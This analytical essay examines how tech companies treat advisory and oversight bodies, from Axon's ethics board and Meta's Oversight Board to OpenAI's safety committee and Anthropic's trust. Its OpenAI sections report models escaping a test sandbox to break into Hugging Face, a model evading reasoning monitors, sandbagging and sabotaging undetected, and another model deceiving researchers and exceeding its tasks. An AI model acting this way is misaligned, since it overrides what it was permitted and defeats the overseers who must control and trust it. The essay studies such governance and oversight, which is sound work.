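Axon followed some important advice from its AI ethics board. In 2019 it agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras, because the board thought the technology wasn't reliable enough to use responsibly. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). It is hard to say how much business Axon gave up by leaving out face recognition, but it was less than it might seem, because a few months later California banned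 the technology on police body cameras for three years.

The board then spent more than a year considering a proposal for drones that could fire a Taser. Axon wanted a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

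On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that streamed live video. The company's ethics board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman of New York University, said he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

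Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time the company had announced a much larger project without asking them, so it had bypassed them more than overridden them. Only eight members had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it but still resigned over the announcement.

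Axon paused the project. It said in a statement, quoted in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), that the announcement "was intended to initiate a conversation". EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked the people who had protested on social media and the members who had resigned, one of whom worked for EFF. The resignations probably helped bring about the pause, but they came during a public outcry, and Axon gave up little by pausing. Friedman pointed out that on its own best timeline Axon was a couple of years from having anything to sell (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

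That September Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice president, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website. In July 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and a spokesperson said it was still exploring the Taser drone in its research programme, though it had no such drone for sale.

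Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of several thousand names. Axon described the test as early field research, not a product launch. Friedman objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or testing. Axon had made its 2019 promise because the technology was unreliable then, so it could reasonably reconsider once the technology improved. But the people who had persuaded it to wait no longer had any part in that decision.

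### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019) wrote for the company in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It was to meet four times that year and then publish a summary of its discussions, but the announcement gave it no power to delay or stop anything.

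Google wanted a range of opinion on its AI ethics council, and its choices included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant." Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, left the council, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*.

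On 4 April Google ended the council before it met, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The council gave no advice, so its collapse is not evidence of whether Google would have followed any. It does show how hard it is to give a new council legitimacy through the choice of members. James's presence might have reassured conservatives who distrusted Google, but it made many of the people who would have had to act on the council's advice distrust the council. Removing her would have angered conservatives. Google had no legal duty to keep the council, and the council had no record of useful advice, so closing it was the easiest option.

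The employees had more influence than the advisers. Google lost one adviser when Acquisti left, but a dispute with thousands of staff threatened its ability to keep and recruit the engineers it needed.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In 2025, OpenAI began informally consulting experts on mental health and child development. It wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the experts would advise on products, research and policy, but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". On 14 October it introduced them as the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The council is separate from the company's internal safety bodies.

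According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), council members had already advised on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. This advice helped OpenAI do something it had already decided to do, so following it took little restraint.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff. When people criticised the plan, Altman replied that the company was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026.

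In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its progress with the erotic mode. All eight members objected, the Wall Street Journal later reported. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". By then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company had told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns, so it seems to have been informing the members rather than consulting them.

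Figures on the software OpenAI uses to estimate users' ages supported the worry about minors. At one point, the software classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let up to 12 million of them into adult mode, though many would never have tried it. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*).

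In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users" and still believed in "treating adults like adults". The statement didn't mention the council. In mid-March the Journal made the January warning public and reported that OpenAI hoped to launch in about a month, according to Futurism.

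On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the reasons. Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica without producing illegal material, such as scenes of incest or bestiality, and the age checks were still unreliable. Some employees couldn't see how the project served OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business. In the same week it closed Sora, its video generator, as it cut back on side projects.

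The council got the result it wanted, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI deferred to it. If OpenAI had accepted the January warning, it would presumably have stopped then. It was still preparing a launch two months later, and it changed its plans when investors, employees and engineers all had objections of their own. If the council's advice made a difference, it may have done so mainly after the Journal published it, by giving those critics an expert opinion to cite. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the advice influenced the decision.

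OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of erotic conversations and of attachment to a chatbot. This suggests the council had some influence, because the plan is closer to the council's warning about dependence than to the investors' complaint about money. But a promise of research can be a convenient way to drop a product without admitting a mistake.

In early September ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied and the feature had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). No launch had been reported by early December. OpenAI hasn't released the product, so it hasn't overridden the council. If it releases the product without consulting the council again, or despite renewed objections, there will be a stronger case for saying that it overrode the objections raised at the January meeting.

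### Rulings and recommendations at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board that began work in 2020. Its members, who include academics, former journalists and human rights specialists, hear appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* states that Meta must implement these rulings. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and their enforcement. Meta may reject these recommendations, but it publishes a response to each one, which is a form of "comply or explain".

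In 2023, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The Oversight Board issued a binding ruling that Meta had to remove the video, and a non-binding recommendation that it suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

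The Board's binding power covers the decisions that affect Meta least. Removing or restoring one video makes little difference to a company with billions of users, whereas a new rule may require new software and retraining for thousands of moderators, or annoy a government. Even the binding rulings bind Meta only because it promised to obey them. Meta has kept that promise, which shows that a company can bind itself on small matters, but not that it would do so on large ones.

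Both sides publish figures for the recommendations:

- The Oversight Board (2026), in its annual report for 2024, says that Meta has implemented 74 percent of 317 recommendations, is making progress on them, or reports that it already does what they ask.
- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of 326 recommendations.

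Neither figure is a compliance rate. The Board's figure includes recommendations to do things Meta says it was already doing, so these may have changed nothing. Meta's figure includes recommendations it has agreed only to consider. The remaining 20 or 26 percent is probably a better guide to open refusal, although a company can also report progress on a recommendation while gradually abandoning it.

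Meta gives more detail in an appendix on the recommendations it was tracking in the second half of 2025:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Meta had therefore completed 21 of these 89 recommendations. It had finished half of those on transparency but only about a seventh of those on policy. This may be because publishing information is easier than rewriting a rule, or because more of the policy recommendations were recent.

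Meta assigns these labels itself. The Board makes its own assessment and looks for published evidence of changes, but it has to rely on what Meta tells it about much of what happens inside the company. Some results can be measured. After Board recommendations, Meta began telling more users when it had removed their posts because a government said they broke local law. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), notification rates rose over a year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

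The Board had much less influence on Meta's largest recent change of policy. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Users could now call gay people mentally ill, for example, or refer to women as "household objects or property". Meta also stopped scanning its platforms for less serious violations. Zuckerberg said the old system had made "too many mistakes" and censored too much, but the company gave no examples or error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

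That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, and issued 17 recommendations about them. The Board could still overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts. But it judges posts partly by Meta's own policies, so when Meta loosens a policy, it also changes part of the standard the Board applies.

Later in 2025 Meta asked the Board for advice on Community Notes, the system of user-written comments that had replaced fact-checkers in the United States. According to Turner, Meta asked which factors it should consider when introducing the system in other countries. It had not asked the Board beforehand whether to replace the fact-checkers, but the Board criticised that decision anyway. CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (March 2026) reported the Board's finding that Community Notes was not an effective replacement for the fact-checking programme.

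Dawn reported that the Board had acknowledged frustrations in a review of its first five years. Meta still pays for the Board and has widened its remit to include decisions to disable whole accounts. Meta can point to the Board's respected outsiders when governments ask how it polices itself, and it now promotes the Board as a model for the industry. This gives Meta a good reason to keep the Board and obey its rulings on posts, but doesn't require the company to accept expensive recommendations.

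### What advisers lose by resigning

Resignation is the strongest sanction most outside advisers have, but they can use it only once. Members of Axon's ethics board had valued what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning, which they used to warn legislators and the public about products that didn't exist yet. After resigning, they published a report in January 2023 calling for accuracy thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone fired. But Axon no longer had to discuss the report with them, and they could not see its plans in advance.

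The inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV helps explain why a threat to resign can restrain a company more than the resignation itself. Suppose a company would gain 8 by ignoring its council and faces no legal punishment. A mass resignation would do 6 in damage to its reputation, and the future value of having a trusted council is 4. The total is 10, so the company follows the council's advice. If it misjudges the members' mood and they resign, it suffers the damage of 6 and no longer has a trusted council to protect. It can then recruit more cautious advisers, whose departure would attract less notice. If that departure would do only 2 in damage, and hardly anyone trusts the new council, the company will ignore its advice for a gain of 3. These numbers are invented, but Axon's choice of a council led by its own executive fits the pattern.

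Resignations also have more effect when members leave together and give reasons. When nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned with a joint statement, it made national news. By June 2026, OpenAI's page introducing its well-being council listed six members instead of eight, with no explanation. The two may have left for ordinary reasons, and there is no evidence that they left in protest. But if they did, the public did not learn of their objections, and OpenAI faced no consequences.

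Employees who object risk more than outside advisers do. An executive who led OpenAI's product policy lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode, though the company says the dismissal was unrelated. An outside expert with a university post can be blunter, and the language reported from the January meeting suggests that at least one was.

Publishing advice does not use up the adviser's influence in the same way. Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company in April 2025 and again in March 2026, and kept its access throughout. But a company can get used to criticism. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that ethics advice is useful but that "law needs to be a backstop", because commercial pressure can too easily override non-binding advice.

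The Oversight Board's freedom to criticise also depends on money. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and in 2024 promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it committed an undisclosed additional amount to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling, but Meta can still decline to renew the funding without having to dismiss anyone.

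## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board safety committee

Besides its outside well-being council, OpenAI has two bodies with a standing role in decisions about powerful new models. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company managers, recommends whether a model is safe enough to release, but the chief executive can reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee, a panel of board directors, can stop a release.

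### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. It is the company's safety framework, meaning its published policy on which model abilities require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, but it had not replaced the 2025 version by early September.

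The framework covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical level could open a new one. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

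Suppose OpenAI has trained a model and wants to sell access to it:

1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, because refusals would hide what it can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can go beyond the scores and ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.
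3. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive has designated, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
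6. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

The Safety Advisory Group decides a few questions itself, including whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, but it can only advise on releases. The company's leadership appoints the chair and members for one year at a time, and the group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive can therefore override the group, bypass it or replace it within a year without breaking any rule.

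The Senate majority leader has similar power over the parliamentarian, who has kept her job since 2012, so the group could still be influential despite its weak formal position. But the parliamentarian's rulings usually leak. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, while the public receives the company's reasons for a release, which need not include the group's advice. Researchers could compare FDA committees' votes with the agency's decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for this group.

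### If a rival goes first

OpenAI kept the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

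The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to give that help.

The last condition keeps the clause from starting a downward spiral between companies that all follow it, because each company has to stay more protective than the one it cites. Suppose OpenAI and a second careful company both score 8 out of 10 for protection, and a reckless third company releases a comparable model at 3. The two careful companies could each drop to 4, but neither could then cite the other as a reason to go lower. However, the clause does let the least careful company in the industry determine how far the others may lower their protection.

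The argument also works better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk. But a model that might hack something without being told to adds danger regardless of how a rival's model behaves. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased.

Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A careless release by a rival could therefore soften the group's recommendation without OpenAI invoking the clause, and so without an announcement.

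### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was meant to examine. That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body, and Altman left it. According to The Decoder, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman.

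The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its legal structure. A nonprofit had controlled the business, and investors' profits had been capped. OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change but allowed it in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, has compared OpenAI's conduct since then with those commitments.

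Under these agreements the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, and it is supposed to have a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. The chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings.

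Kolter interprets the committee's remit broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in an interview published by Fortune (2025). The interviewer's examples of what the committee might stop ranged from technology for making weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

This is a veto, which the Safety Advisory Group does not have. In the inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV, the expected punishment pS was close to zero for a chief executive who ignored the advisory group. But if OpenAI defied the committee, it would be breaking a commitment to two state attorneys general, who could presumably take it to court if they found out. The agreements call for regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorneys general, but nothing about those meetings is public.

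The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. OpenAI had until late October to name a second. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

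### Two requests for a delay

On 12 May 2026, Kolter described how the committee had used its authority. He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and this too had delayed a model. He added that the committee had met no pushback.

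Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a company press release, because he was under oath and because Not For Private Gain, which has little reason to flatter OpenAI, accepts it as a sign that the halting power works. But the committee would also have met no pushback if it had asked only for delays it expected to get. A request for a three-day delay tests the company's compliance far less than a request for a three-month delay that lets a competitor launch first. Kolter also spoke of requesting a delay, although the committee can now require one.

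The informal delays may be the more important part of his testimony. Governments accused of breaking GATT rules conceded more before a panel ruled than afterwards, and OpenAI's managers may likewise fix problems because they know the committee will ask about them. If so, the committee has more influence than its two formal requests suggest. But it is also possible that the committee received incomplete answers and let the releases proceed a little late.

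OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether anything about them changed. It has not published the contract containing the right of approval or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. It also has not explained which decisions it counts as concerning "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the veto extends.

It is also unclear how well equipped the committee is. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have been speaking loosely, but his description leaves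 out the nonprofit's most important power.

According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's side presented testimony to the jury from a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and an expert on nonprofit governance. Each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

### The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in hacking ability. For models at that level, OpenAI's safety framework lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. These protect against a model that causes harm by itself, without a malicious user. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them and so of breaking California's new AI safety law, which requires companies to follow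 their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the requirement's wording was ambiguous.

Both readings have some support in the text. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the hacking risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it doesn't include autonomy as a condition. The Midas Project's reading probably fits the wording better, though OpenAI can fairly answer that the safeguard has little purpose if the model can't act alone for long.

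The advisers and the company apparently agreed, so this was not an override. It looks more like the quiet norm revision that Chafetz and Pozen describe, though it may equally have been an honest drafting mistake. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when it became inconvenient, and cited the agreement of a group it appoints.

In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. Critics call the new document a watered-down version of the old one. They say it omits the promise to stop developing a Critical model and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking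 the new framework, so they doubt that the company will keep promises found only in the old one. If the critics are right, legal enforcement now covers less of the advisers' work than people had assumed in February.

### Hugging Face and the Preparedness team

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The important decisions came weeks earlier, and the known decision-makers were neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's safety committee.

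On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders traced suspicious activity to one of the company's hacking evaluations. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", and it continued. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. Staff patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, later explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

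Everyone seems to have followed the advice they were given, but the advice was wrong. It is not known whether anyone told the board's committee about the earlier escapes, or asked the Safety Advisory Group whether testing should continue. The framework makes it easy not to ask, because its main checkpoint comes just before a release, when staff submit their reports. These models caused damage earlier, during testing. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

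The advisers' sources of information were also changing. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, in July. The company's reported reason was streamlining (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the story and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The head of safety systems had announced his departure that same month.

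A reorganisation of this kind could weaken the Safety Advisory Group even if its members and remit stayed the same. The group judges a model largely from reports that other people write. If the evaluators moved into teams whose managers wanted to ship the model, the group might receive more optimistic reports and give more optimistic advice. Leadership could then follow all of that advice. It is not known whether anything like this happened at OpenAI.

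### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release, and an official described the delay as voluntary.

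Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It slowed development instead. It stopped certain training for about two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. OpenAI can reasonably argue that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. But it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it did not make that update.

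The restraint required extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, set out new monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the training it covers. Constantin reported that the system samples every piece of text a model produces and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the company also said that the incident had made them more urgent.

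In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for this judgment. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, with tasks so hard that a model might cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

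But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The case for releasing it therefore depended heavily on its good behaviour in tests, which OpenAI was becoming less able to check by reading the model's reasoning.

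Somebody had to decide that the first set of results outweighed the second. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation, and Altman or a deputy should have decided whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI mentioned neither the group nor the board's committee in its announcements of 7 August, 1 September or 3 September, so it is unclear from them whether the group recommended release unanimously, was divided, or was overruled.

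Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI with pausing work and recognising that the framework was out of date, but objected that the company was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of applying standards set beforehand. Improvising also weakens the advisers. The Safety Advisory Group had no written Critical standard to cite, so any objection would have been its members' opinion against that of the executives who appoint them. The Senate parliamentarian, by contrast, can tell a majority leader that a provision fails a test Congress wrote decades ago.

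OpenAI did not invoke the clause about careless rivals in any of the three announcements. This is weak evidence against the prediction that companies abandon advice when competitors ignore similar advice, though it is hard to know how much pressure OpenAI was under to invoke the clause.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, in which the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks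 they gave it. The model was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made this behaviour more dangerous.

This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a finished product on safety grounds. If the company did not take its framework seriously, it would have found a reason to launch. It had also just spent the summer explaining a break-in by its own models, so another failure would have been unusually damaging.

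However, OpenAI gave up less commercially than it appears. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them and opens their applications without permission, and OpenAI had just launched a stronger model than any it had sold before. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the decision within a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. In that climate, holding a model back probably hurt OpenAI's reputation among investors and customers less than it would have a year earlier, and may even have improved it.

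It is also unclear whose judgment prevailed. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release, with Altman agreeing. Altman could have cancelled the launch before the group finished its work, or Kolter's committee could have made clear that it would refuse to approve the release. All three would lead to the same announcement, but they would have different implications for the next model, because only the last would show that the veto works against a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

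### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once used a binding power against the chief executive's wishes and lost. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were D'Angelo, the researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They had the authority to do this because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote, and the dismissal took effect at once.

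The board had no authority over the people and money OpenAI depended on. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of some $86 billion, and the turmoil made the sale unlikely to go ahead. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

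Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. WIRED's *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'* says the dismissal "backfired". D'Angelo is still on the board, which Altman has since rejoined.

The board reversed its decision to fire Altman without a court ordering it to. The directors had the power to remove him, but much of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers' knowledge, and the researchers could leave. If they had, the board would have controlled a company with few staff and no obvious source of money, while Altman continued the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing him. Even a director who was certain that Altman should be fired had reason to doubt that firing him would make AI safer.

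The board made its position worse by explaining so little. Employees who might have sympathised had only one vague phrase to go on. Granovetter's thresholds help explain how quickly the rest followed. Signing was risky for the first few employees, but after several hundred had signed, the risk was being left behind at an empty company. So we can't infer from the number of signatures how many employees were sure that the board was wrong.

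The reversal of the 2023 dismissal does not show that the committee's power over releases is equally weak. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety. Dismissing a popular founder is also far more provocative than delaying a model by a month, which threatens nobody's career. The present committee is backed by the agreements with two states, which the 2023 directors lacked. Its members can also point to test results, and employees may ask to see a summary of them, so a delay need not look as arbitrary as the dismissal did.

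Still, the attorneys general can't make researchers stay, and the committee's members depend on the rest of the board to keep their seats. A chief executive backed by staff and investors could press for a new chair without ever defying the current one. GPT-6.1 Astra was easy to stop because it had deceived the people testing it. The committee would need far more support to hold back a model that had passed its tests, that the staff were proud of, and that a competitor was about to match.

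## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside evaluators

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but does not choose the company's directors. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a small body of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board but has no known power to halt a release itself.

### The trustees

The Trust has five seats and had four members in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined that month.

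When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company".

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The ban on owning equity evidently doesn't stop trustees from later taking a job at the company, and a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to avoid displeasing the company. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee.

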